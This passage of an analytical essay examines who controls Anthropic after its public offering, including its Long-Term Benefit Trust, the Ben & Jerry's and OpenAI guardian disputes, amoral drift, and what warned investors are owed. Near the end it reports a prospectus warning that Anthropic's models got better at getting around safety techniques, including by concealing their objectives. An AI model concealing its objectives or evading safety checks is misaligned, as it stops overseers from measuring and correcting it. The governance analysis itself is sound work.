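The public offering changed who can gather the votes to overrule the Trust. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can't reach a majority without them, let alone a supermajority. In a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic created Class E stock for employees at the offering and limited its votes to a few matters, probably including the Trust.

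On this reading, the old failsafe has passed from investors to insiders. The founders can't use it alone, so the trustees have some protection from the people they are most likely to disagree with. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, likewise reports that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties. But the employees work for the founders, and most people at a company worth more than a trillion dollars have some reason to care about its share price. How much the employees protect the trustees depends on whether they would side with them or with their own managers in a dispute over safety.

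Investors have lost a weapon against the Trust. Under the old rule, a big enough group of them could in principle have abolished it because it was costing them money. Now they would first have to persuade the founders. (Whether anyone should have such a power is a separate question.)

Anthropic also planned for the Trust losing its Class T stock. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions would give directors the same freedom to balance interests as at any other PBC, and the new owner would choose most of the directors.

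### What Anthropic told investors about returns

In its old notice, OpenAI put the mission ahead of profit and likened an investment to a donation. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic instead told stock buyers about its directors' balancing duty. Stockholders might lose out in that balancing, but directors must consider their interests every time.

The warning about votes is much blunter. Investors in Anthropic learn that the founders and the Trust will decide nearly everything and that Class A stockholders can do nothing about it. Anthropic asks its investors to give up control and trust the people who have it to weigh their interests fairly, whereas OpenAI asked its investors to give up a claim to profit.

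Mowshowitz titled two parts of his commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits" and "There Will Be No Dividends". Neither message is unusual for a fast-growing technology company with a stated mission. His main complaint is that the prospectus is too reassuring. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as it could, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't offer to slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does the same.

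An investor reading it that way would expect Anthropic to spend money on safety where this also helps the business, but not to give up a major product while rivals carried on. That expectation is very different from investing in "the spirit of a donation", though it might be accurate.

Anthropic has made one large sacrifice at its stockholders' expense. Lichtenberg reports that it gave about 5% of its stock, or 846.8 million nonvoting shares, to its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Investors knew about the gift before they bought, so they could allow for it in the price they were willing to pay. They can't do that with a decision to hold back a model, because nobody knows in advance when such a decision will come or how much it will cost.

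### The critics' case

For three years, outsiders could do little to verify the Trust's independence. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) pointed out that Anthropic had not published the terms, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that nobody had shown it could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops was still asking the company to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement.

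Anthropic answered much of this later that month. The exhibits to its prospectus include the trust and founder agreements, according to Rijo. Anyone can now check the terms, but their publication is only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted scrutiny, because securities law gave it a strong reason to disclose documents that determine who controls the company.

The complaint about empty seats has lasted longer. In 2024 AI Lab Watch noted that the Trust had not replaced two of its five trustees, who had left in December and April, or filled a vacancy on the company's board. Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's board seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. One of the five trustee positions was also vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

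With Kreps's seat vacant, the board had three directors from the Trust and three from stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive would break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trustees had the right to elect a majority, but for at least four months they left the seat empty, which gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote. They may simply have been looking for the right person, but the delay left the Trust without a majority even though nobody had overruled it.

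There are also doubts about the trustees' expertise. Anthropic said in 2023 that they would have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of the five it appointed then, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz describes them as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

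This criticism is fair as a description of who the trustees are. But trustees mostly choose directors and judge their performance, and experience running large institutions helps with that. The lack of a safety specialist would matter more if the trustees had to decide for themselves whether a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 was believable.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, raised a related concern with Stokel-Walker, calling the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's leaders took part in choosing the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or could make the trustees less independent of the company.

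The most serious criticism is that the Trust has no direct say in what Anthropic does. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. If the trustees disagree with a decision, they have to remove directors, and they "may not be able to remove a majority". Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

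Anthropic said from the beginning that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in daily business. In its view, profit and the public benefit don't conflict in most decisions, because safety research depends on building advanced models and commercial success pays for those models. It wanted the Trust for extreme events and long-range issues. For example, the trustees could make sure the company's leaders had good reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. They would do this through the directors, who would know that the Trust could replace them.

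That is a reasonable account of how boards work in general, since managers in ordinary companies pay attention to stockholders even though stockholders don't run the company. But ordinary stockholders can watch the share price and quarterly results, while the trustees have to find out whether a company is becoming careless, which is harder to observe and easier to explain away. Some decisions about catastrophic risk also can't wait for the next election of directors.

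The trustees do have some influence short of removing people. Anthropic describes them as advisers to the board and the company's leaders as well as electors of directors. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, hold seats that the Trust fills. (Anthropic named the Trust when it announced Narasimhan's appointment, while loops worked out Liddell's by elimination.)

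Anthropic (2026) has also begun reporting publicly on its mission, which the PBC statute doesn't require. Daniela Amodei writes in the *Public Benefit Report* that when the company claims progress toward its mission, she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." The company plans to publish a report every year. Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the trustees add a closing commentary. The company chose the goals and wrote the assessment, so the trustees' commentary deserves the most attention. They could use it to say that the company was failing, without removing anyone.

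### The release example, vote by vote

Suppose Anthropic has the hypothetical $4 billion model, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and could make it safer by waiting six months. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide whether to wait, though the board and the Trust might also have to approve.

If Amodei decides to wait, investors can do little about it. Public stockholders can vote against the founders' three directors at the next election, but they will lose. They can't vote on the Trust's directors, and Amazon and Google can't vote on either group. A stockholder with at least $2 million in shares could sue, but a court would ask only whether a person of sound judgment might have waited. The $4 billion loss would also be less than 0.3% of Anthropic's value, which was about $1.4 trillion at the offer price.

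Suppose Amodei wants to release the model and the Trust's three directors want to wait. If the question reaches the board and the founders' three directors support him, the seventh director decides, and a vote to wait would stop the release four to three. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the release would go ahead. The trustees could then do nothing more on the board, because replacing their own three directors would gain them no votes and they can't remove the seventh without the nominating committee's consent. If the seventh seat were empty and the old rule on ties still applied, Amodei would break the tie in favor of the release, unless he had a conflict of interest.

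The trustees might instead disagree with the directors they elected. Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who holds the Trust's other filled seat, owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders and don't take orders from the trustees. If they approved the release, the trustees could remove all three and elect people who would oppose it. The new directors would still need a fourth vote, and the company could release the model before the trustees had recruited them.

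The trustees might not even find out about a model release beforehand. They are entitled to notice when Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model, but selling access to a model that stays on the company's own computers may not count as a transfer. OpenAI's safety committee is in a stronger position because it can halt a release itself.

If the Trust's directors won the seventh vote and stopped the release, the founders could try to overrule the Trust with the employees' votes. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023 and defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, but would have to use it while they still worked there, because they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. They might well support the founders, particularly if they thought the delay would let a rival take the market. But if enough of the engineers who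 had tested the model believed the 1 in 1,000 estimate and wanted the six-month delay, the founders would not have enough votes.

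## Should investors be able to remove the mission's guardians?

Public investors in Anthropic can't remove the trustees, however much money the trustees cost them. The Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter think investors in such a company are safer if they or other voters can end a mission guardian's authority. Fried and Reiter call this removal power a "kill switch" and argue that guardians nobody can remove may damage the mission as well as the investment.

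A company can pay its directors in stock, which gives them a reason to pursue profit. Fried and Reiter argue that it has no similar way to reward guardians for pursuing a mission as open-ended as benefiting humanity. If investors can't replace the guardians either, the guardians are what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals".

Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with stock will pressure them until they give in. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen but think guardians may also do too much. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They found only three companies that had profit-seeking investors and also had guardians who could override them for a mission that conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.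 They think the first two have already suffered double trouble.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

By 1999, stock in Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker known for progressive politics, had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-seat board on which it filled only two seats. The other nine went to independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could have one removed.

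Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. They had much less power than the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who controlled the whole business.

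For two decades Unilever and the board kept their disputes private. The board later said that Unilever had dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 because the directors objected.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A local licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, overrode Unilever's objections, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in those territories and not renew Zinger's license. Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board publicly disowned that promise. Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in particular places, so Fried and Reiter think the board could achieve its aim only by leaving Israel entirely.

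Senators and the State Department criticized the decision, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him everything he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories. The board sued Unilever the next month, settled in December, and sued again in 2024.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that ended the service of Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. For now, none of the directors whom the owner supposedly could not remove is still serving, though they have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

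### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Gioino (2026), in a Fortune article about their paper, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

Little of this is clearly the guardians' doing. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and Business Insider, which Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in the share price, blamed rising commodity costs in its headline. The longer period includes January 2022, when investors learned of Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Reuters linked the later departure of Unilever's chief executive to that bid and to the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz. (Peltz had also advised him to end the boycott, so the causes are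 not entirely separate.)

The pension funds' sales probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. By Gioino's count, the state funds together sold almost $1 billion in shares, which other investors bought.

The costs that clearly came from the dispute are smaller. In its settlement with the board, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or support for the farmers who grow them. These commitments total at least $25 million, not counting legal fees, lost management time and the value of the Israeli business. The spin-off is weak evidence that the dispute cost Unilever more, because the company gave up all its ice cream brands, including Magnum, which outsells Ben & Jerry's.

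The guardians caused Unilever serious trouble, but nobody has shown that they cost it billions. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason to check the figures, though not to dismiss the argument.

### Did the guardians defeat their own missions?

There is better support for the claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim. Before 2021 Zinger held a license that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew, and he now owns the local business.

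But the directors failed because Unilever could bypass them. A power to remove them would have let Unilever win sooner. It would have helped the directors' cause only if fear of dismissal had kept them from acting, and then the sales they objected to would have continued under the old license.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was never part of the mission. The company's articles called its mission "progressive, nonpartisan", and the priorities written down in 2000 concerned things like sustainability, philanthropy and farming. If they are right, the directors exceeded their mandate, and Unilever might have asked a court to enforce the mandate's limits. Investors could then seek a narrower mandate instead of the power to dismiss directors whenever they disagree with them.

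At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern there, because most of those directors lost their seats and safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start rival companies. They conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

That is possible, but it depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. They might have kept their seats and lost their influence more slowly. A power to remove directors would not have protected the mission that week either. The investors wanted Altman back, so they would presumably have used that power against the board, with much the same result.

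### What a removal power deters

Fried and Reiter expect investors to use a removal power rarely and guardians to avoid provoking its use. Fried told Gioino that guardians "will back off" when investors strongly dislike their plans.

They also think investors would hesitate to remove guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger, because some would agree with the guardians and others would fear public criticism or government intervention. Removal takes a supermajority, so a modest minority can block it. They therefore expect investors to remove guardians mostly for behaving unreasonably.

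A wise decision can cost investors as much as a foolish one. In the hypothetical release example, waiting six months leaves the stockholders of a $1 trillion company about $3.1 billion worse off on balance, even if it prevents 900 expected deaths. The stockholders will see the lost profit in the accounts but, like everyone else, won't see any catastrophe the delay prevented.

Guardians who expect to be removed for such a decision have a reason not to make it. They might also decide to give way now and save their influence for a worse emergency, and they could reason the same way every time. Fried and Reiter partly concede this, writing that a removal power makes guardians less able to achieve their mission and more likely to do too little.

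The Trust's designers seem to have recognized this tension too. Morley and colleagues explain that the supermajority needed to overrule the trustees would rise over time, partly because commitment to the mission would matter more as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. That makes sense if mistakes are likely early on and disastrous later. It also means investors would find the trustees hardest to remove when an overreaching Trust could cost them the most.

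### Anthropic after its offering

When Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, they could still describe Anthropic as a company whose investors could vote to dismiss its guardians. They noted that the founders might block such a vote if willing to sacrifice returns, but expected a public offering to make this harder by diluting the founders' stakes.

The offering instead weakened investors' power over the Trust. Outside investors can no longer overrule it without the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need only the employees' help to overrule it. Investors have also lost the director they used to elect, whose consent Fried and Reiter had listed as another possible check on the Trust's majority.

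The trustees therefore still have to worry about being removed, but by insiders rather than investors. Founders with billions of dollars in stock would probably resist trustees who were about to ruin the company, which gives investors some indirect protection. Investors lose that protection if the founders and trustees agree on an expensive sacrifice.

The effect on the mission depends largely on whether insiders judge safety better than investors do. Anthropic's employees know far more about its models than a pension fund does, but many of them also have a larger share of their wealth in one stock than any pension fund would.

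### Amoral drift

The opposite worry is that profit-seeking gradually wears down a company's social commitments. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They argued that shareholders often care about more than money, and that companies should serve those wider preferences. A company may still drift toward pure profit even if most of its shareholders don't want it to.

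Suppose a share in a clean company is worth $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $105. A shareholder might give up the extra $5 to prevent the pollution if the decision were theirs alone. But in a company with a million shareholders, one person's refusal to sell will almost certainly not stop the takeover. So each shareholder sells, and the polluter takes over. Directors who foresee this may start polluting themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize the value of the shares.

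Their remedies include charter provisions that protect the social commitment, shares with unequal voting rights, and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders, whereas Fried and Reiter's remedy returns some of it.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a vote on removing guardians differs from a takeover bid. An investor who refuses the bid gives up $5 whatever happens. An investor who votes to keep the guardians loses money only if that vote decides the result, so following one's conscience costs almost nothing. This gives some support to Fried and Reiter's hope that investors would spare guardians in a real emergency. (Fund managers vote on behalf of other people's savings, though, and may feel less free to follow their own consciences.)

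Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, first applied the theory of amoral drift to AI companies in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, revises the theory by arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also own a large claim on future profits.

Employees on a salary usually prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. But stock gives them a share of the gains if it succeeds, and skilled AI researchers can easily find other work if it fails. A technology company that supplies computing power can gain from a start-up's growth and can also halt the start-up's work. Start-ups have too little cash to pay for scarce talent and computing power, so they can't easily avoid creating superstakeholders.

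On this theory, Anthropic's new arrangement looks worrying because the employees whose votes could help the founders overrule the Trust are superstakeholders, who can also threaten to quit. Outside investors with a removal power at least could not have made that threat.

The Harvard chapter considers ways to change the incentives instead. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a three-year test would miss dangers that take a decade to appear. A company could also borrow through "flexible low yield paper", which is low-interest debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission. Existing owners who pushed for profit would therefore lose part of their stake. But it would be difficult to find enough lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

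The chapter and Fried and Reiter's paper both rely heavily on the events at OpenAI in 2023, one to show that guardians are too weak and the other to show that they are reckless. Both readings are plausible, because the directors tried to do something drastic without the power to see it through. Letting investors remove the guardians would address the recklessness but weaken the guardians further.

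### Why start-ups resist guardians

Weiss, who studies how AI start-ups divide control and profits, explains why guardians are weak even when nobody can dismiss them. Founders and investors normally share control of a start-up, which helps people with different skills and tolerance for risk to trust one another. Giving control to outsiders with no financial stake still leaves founders and investors with other sources of influence. Investors usually provide money in stages and can refuse the next stage. Large technology companies can withhold computing power, and founders have knowledge the company can't replace. Weiss argues that even guardians who cared only about the public might give in if the start-up would otherwise fail.

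Weiss also separates conflicts of interest from lack of competence. A director with no stock has less reason to hide a danger but may be worse than a founder at noticing one, because founders know the product better. Investors with a removal power could replace guardians who missed a danger, but this would help little because investors usually know even less about the models than the guardians do.

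Weiss also worries that if unusual structures scare off investors and skilled staff, society may lose useful inventions and gain little safety in return. Fried similarly complained to Gioino that having to win over the Trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

The financing of the leading companies doesn't fit this concern very well. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before selling shares to the public. Investors seem to mind some restrictions more than others. OpenAI's later backers insisted on ending the profit cap, whereas buyers of Anthropic's stock accepted almost no say in return for an unlimited share of the profits. Investors are also used to founders having control, and Lichtenberg traces parts of Anthropic's share structure to Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

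Weiss may still be right about less sought-after companies, which can't dictate terms. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a guardian structure for their new companies. Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will choose guardians whom investors can't remove.

### Three companies and some older foundations

Three companies are far too few to show that a removal power prevents crises. Only Anthropic had such a power, and its Trust dates from 2023. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without a public crisis and had no removal power, so Anthropic's three years without one are almost no evidence that the power works. The companies also differ in what they make, how much power their guardians have, and whether their guardians sit on the board.

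Older companies controlled by foundations offer a longer record. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and its purposes include medical research. Both have boards that outside investors can't replace. The Harvard chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who found that such companies are relatively profitable.

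Fried and Reiter reject the comparison of OpenAI with Hershey and Novo Nordisk. The Hershey Trust needs chocolate profits to pay for its school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to pay for research, so both missions depend on commercial success. OpenAI's foundation may have to stop a profitable product to fulfill its mission. They also set aside Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla, which have missions or mission-minded owners but no outside investors.

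They are right that Hershey and Novo Nordisk cannot show how guardians behave when the mission requires a large sacrifice. But the two companies are a fair test of another part of the argument. If answering to nobody were enough to make guardians reckless, these boards should have shown it by now. Their record suggests that the danger comes mainly from combining that freedom with a vague mission that conflicts with profit. (They may also be unusually fortunate survivors.)

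Hansmann and Thomsen's work gives mixed guidance on how to design such a body. Some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit motives from taking over management, which seems to favor Anthropic's Trust over OpenAI's overlapping boards. But foundations do better when their directors see themselves as something like owners. The Harvard chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will, given their one-year terms and the early departures, although the trustees can renew those terms without limit.

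Guardians could also answer to somebody other than investors. The OpenAI Foundation's directors already answer to two attorneys general, though Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political clout to protect the mission. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable outside supervisor. A court or public body that could remove trustees only for abusing or neglecting their purpose would leave them free to make decisions that cost investors money. It would need reliable information about what the trustees had done and safeguards against political interference. State officials, for example, ordered the sales of Unilever stock because they objected to the Ben & Jerry's board's position on Israel.

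## Does a warned investor lose the right to complain?

Protecting an AI company's mission will sometimes cost its investors money. Whether those investors can then fairly complain depends largely on what the company promised them.

### A promise with an exception

In *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, Pietroski imagines Morty, who has promised to meet a friend at the station by 3:00. On the way he sees a badly injured child, and stopping to help will make him late. He ought to help and he ought to keep his promise, but he can't do both.

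If Morty had instead said, "I'll be there by 3:00 unless somebody needs urgent help," he could stay with the child and still keep his word, because he wouldn't have promised to be on time in that case.

A company with a mission-first clause can make the same argument about its promise to seek returns. The table compares a promise with this exception to an unconditional one.

| Situation | "Seek returns" and "protect the mission" | "Seek returns if the mission permits" and "protect the mission" |
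|---|---|---|
| The mission permits the profitable release | Releasing fulfills both | Releasing fulfills both |
| The mission requires a delay | The company must fail at one | Delaying fulfills both |

The mission either permits the release or doesn't, so no other situation is possible. As long as the mission is clear on this, the two duties in the last column cannot conflict.

The unconditional duties are also logically consistent. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A company could always seek returns and protect its mission in a world where the safest product earned the most. But McConnell points out in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988) that this is no comfort to someone facing a conflict in the actual world. A company that made the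 conditional promise can keep it even when safety is unprofitable.

The exception also affects what the company owes investors afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes W. D. Ross's view that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the other party somehow. By that reasoning, a company that had promised returns without conditions might owe investors something for a $4 billion delay, even if the delay was right. A company that included the exception has broken no promise and owes no compensation.

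The company might still owe warned investors an explanation. Simon Blackburn gives the example of a coach who picks one player for the team and then encourages the player who missed out. The coach did nothing wrong in choosing, and encourages the other player out of decency.

This argument works only if the exception depends on the mission. Contract lawyers call a promise like "We will seek returns unless we decide not to" illusory, because it commits the company to nothing. An investor can therefore still ask whether the mission was the real reason for a delay.

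An honest mistake is different, because investors knew that somebody would have to apply the clause with imperfect information, and so they accepted the risk of error. For example, directors may not know whether the mission requires them to hold back a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from a genuine dilemma, in which the agent does something wrong whatever they choose.

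Carelessness is harder to excuse. If Morty had knocked the child down while racing to the station, he would have to stay and help, but his friend could still blame him for being late. An AI company likewise creates the danger that triggers its own exception. Its investors agreed to pay for dangerous research, so they can't object to the danger itself. But if engineers skip routine tests and the company then needs six months to fix faults that the tests would have caught, investors can complain about the skipped tests, even though the delay is now right.

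Anthropic's promise to its stockholders is different because its directors must balance stockholders' interests against others. The directors keep that promise if they weigh those interests fairly, even if stockholders lose. A stockholder could complain if the directors never considered the $4 billion.

### Marcus's advice

Marcus thought that real conflicts between duties are common, and that people should therefore arrange their lives and institutions so that they can fulfill all their duties. Greenspan (1983) calls this a second-order principle because it tells people how to manage their other duties.

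A company that adopts a priority clause is following some of this advice, since it settles the ranking before it takes the money. According to Johnson's McMaster University thesis, which examines both sides of the debate over dilemmas, Marcus opposed rewriting moral principles just because they sometimes conflict. The clause doesn't rewrite any principles, because the company still has to keep its promises and has only been more careful about what it promises.

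The company could follow Marcus's advice more fully by refusing investors' money or by not building dangerous systems. A clause lets it keep both the money and the project, but avoids only the conflicts that the wording covers. OpenAI later promised to repay its 2024 investors with interest, apparently with no exception for the mission, and this brought back the kind of conflict that the clause had removed.

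How much a clause achieves also depends on whether a duty still holds when a stronger one outweighs it. Marcus held that when obligations conflict, they "are not erased". On that view, a company that had promised returns unconditionally and then held back a deadly model would have made the right choice and still wronged its investors. A clause would have prevented that wrong by making the promise conditional.

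Greenspan disagrees with Marcus about such cases. In Greenspan's view, the borrower in Plato's case of the borrowed weapon does exactly what they should by keeping it, so feeling guilty about the broken promise would be unreasonable. If that is right, a clause adds little when the danger is obvious, because the danger would have overridden the investors' claim anyway.

The clause matters more when the decision is close. Greenspan argues that when two commitments conflict and the reasons for each are equally strong, morality recommends neither. A board might find the reasons equally strong when it weighs $4 billion of other people's money against a risk it can barely estimate. The investors' agreement to the clause then settles the choice in favor of the mission.

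Johnson objects that Marcus argues in a circle, using guilt as evidence of dilemmas and dilemmas to explain the guilt. The practical advice still holds if Johnson is right, because even someone who believes that every conflict has a right answer has good reason not to make promises they may have to break.

### What investors had reason to expect

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) bases the duty to keep a promise on the expectations it creates. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that she will do something, knowing that the other wants to be sure of it and intending to provide that assurance. If both understand this, she must do it unless the other agrees otherwise or she has a special justification.

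OpenAI gave its early investors no such assurance. It warned them that it might never make a profit, so a delay for the sake of the mission would not disappoint any expectation it had deliberately created.

On Scanlon's account, however, the documents are only part of the evidence. Suppose a chief executive gives an investor the warning, then says over dinner that the lawyers insisted on it and that the company would never really give up a product. The investor may now expect something that contradicts the document, and the chief executive knows it. Scanlon thinks people must take care not to create false expectations that others will rely on to their detriment. If they create one, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, even if they never made a promise.

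Joseph Raz instead held that people make a promise by communicating that they intend to bind themselves. On this view, the remark over dinner might not count as a promise, but the investor could still complain of deception. Under either theory, a company that gave an honest warning and later acted on it would not have wronged the investor.

Investors can also have the opposite complaint, that the company has quietly abandoned its mission. Some may have accepted a weaker claim to profit because they wanted the mission to succeed. If the company no longer pursues it, they made that concession for nothing, and a higher share price might not compensate them.

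### Understanding the terms and being free to refuse them

An investor can understand a mission-first clause without being able to estimate the chance of a disaster. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". If Anthropic may struggle to measure the danger, its stockholders can't be expected to. To understand the clause, they need to know that the mission could cost them money and who will make that decision.

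Even that may be hard to find in a long document. Anthropic's risk warnings to investors total 69,800 words, by Chakravorti's count, and would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate and found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly. But Anthropic put its full name, "Anthropic, PBC", on the cover, so even a buyer who read very little could see that it was a public benefit corporation.

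Buyers had also recently seen how Anthropic's principles could hurt its business. The company had refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

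Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. Someone who bought stock in November can hardly complain if that happens, but an investor from 2025 had only the general terms to rely on.

Most investors could also refuse the terms easily, and SoftBank used that freedom to make OpenAI change them. Employees agreed to the terms too, but under more pressure than a venture capital fund, because their stake was part of their pay. Under the 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC, the vehicle through which OpenAI employees held stakes, a quarter of a member's interest normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly installments over the next three. An employee who disliked the terms and left after two years would give up half the stake.

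### Investing other people's savings

Many people invest through funds and never see the terms. Aestas partly avoided this problem by blocking transfers that would make its assets count as pension "plan assets", and it could force out a member for the same reason. American pension law requires anyone who manages plan assets to act solely in the interests of the plan's members, and it voids agreements that release a manager from that duty. A manager could not have obeyed that law and also put OpenAI's mission first. (Private companies and funds often include such terms to avoid regulation, so OpenAI may not have been thinking about savers' consent.)

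Once a company's stock is listed, pension funds can buy it, but that doesn't make the company's directors responsible for anyone's pension. Index funds buy whatever is in their index, so if a major index adds Anthropic, people who have never heard of the Long-Term Benefit Trust will own a small part of the company through those funds.

Savers generally authorize a fund manager to take investment risks for them, not to give their money to a good cause. But the fund gets only the rights that come with the stock it buys. Anthropic's directors balance several interests, so savers who own its stock through a fund have no right to demand that the directors put stockholders first. If the stock was unsuitable or too expensive, their complaint is against the fund manager.

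The manager may then have a duty to stop a costly delay that the directors have a duty to order. They can't both fulfill their duties, although neither side has conflicting duties of its own. McConnell calls this an interpersonal moral conflict, and the savers' lack of consent is one possible cause.

The price of the stock matters too. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the company put stockholders first, and investors see a 10% chance that the mission will halve its value. They should pay about $95. A saver whose fund paid $95 has already received a $5 discount for taking the risk. If the company hid the risk and the fund paid $100, the saver has a much better complaint.

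Savers in index funds might even gain from caution. They own small parts of many companies, perhaps including the rival that captures the $4 billion. In the invented release example, the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 9 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would also wipe out $5 trillion of other companies' value, the delay is worth $4.5 billion to those companies' owners.

### When a warning comes with a sales pitch

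Investors hear a company's ambitions as well as its warnings. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. It also has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. A company wouldn't commit that much without hoping for enormous revenue, so investors might conclude that its mission will rarely limit its growth.

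The two messages are compatible because a company can plan to grow quickly and still be willing to stop. A high valuation doesn't invalidate the warning, since the price partly reflects buyers' own hopes. The company misleads investors if it encourages hopes it knows are false.

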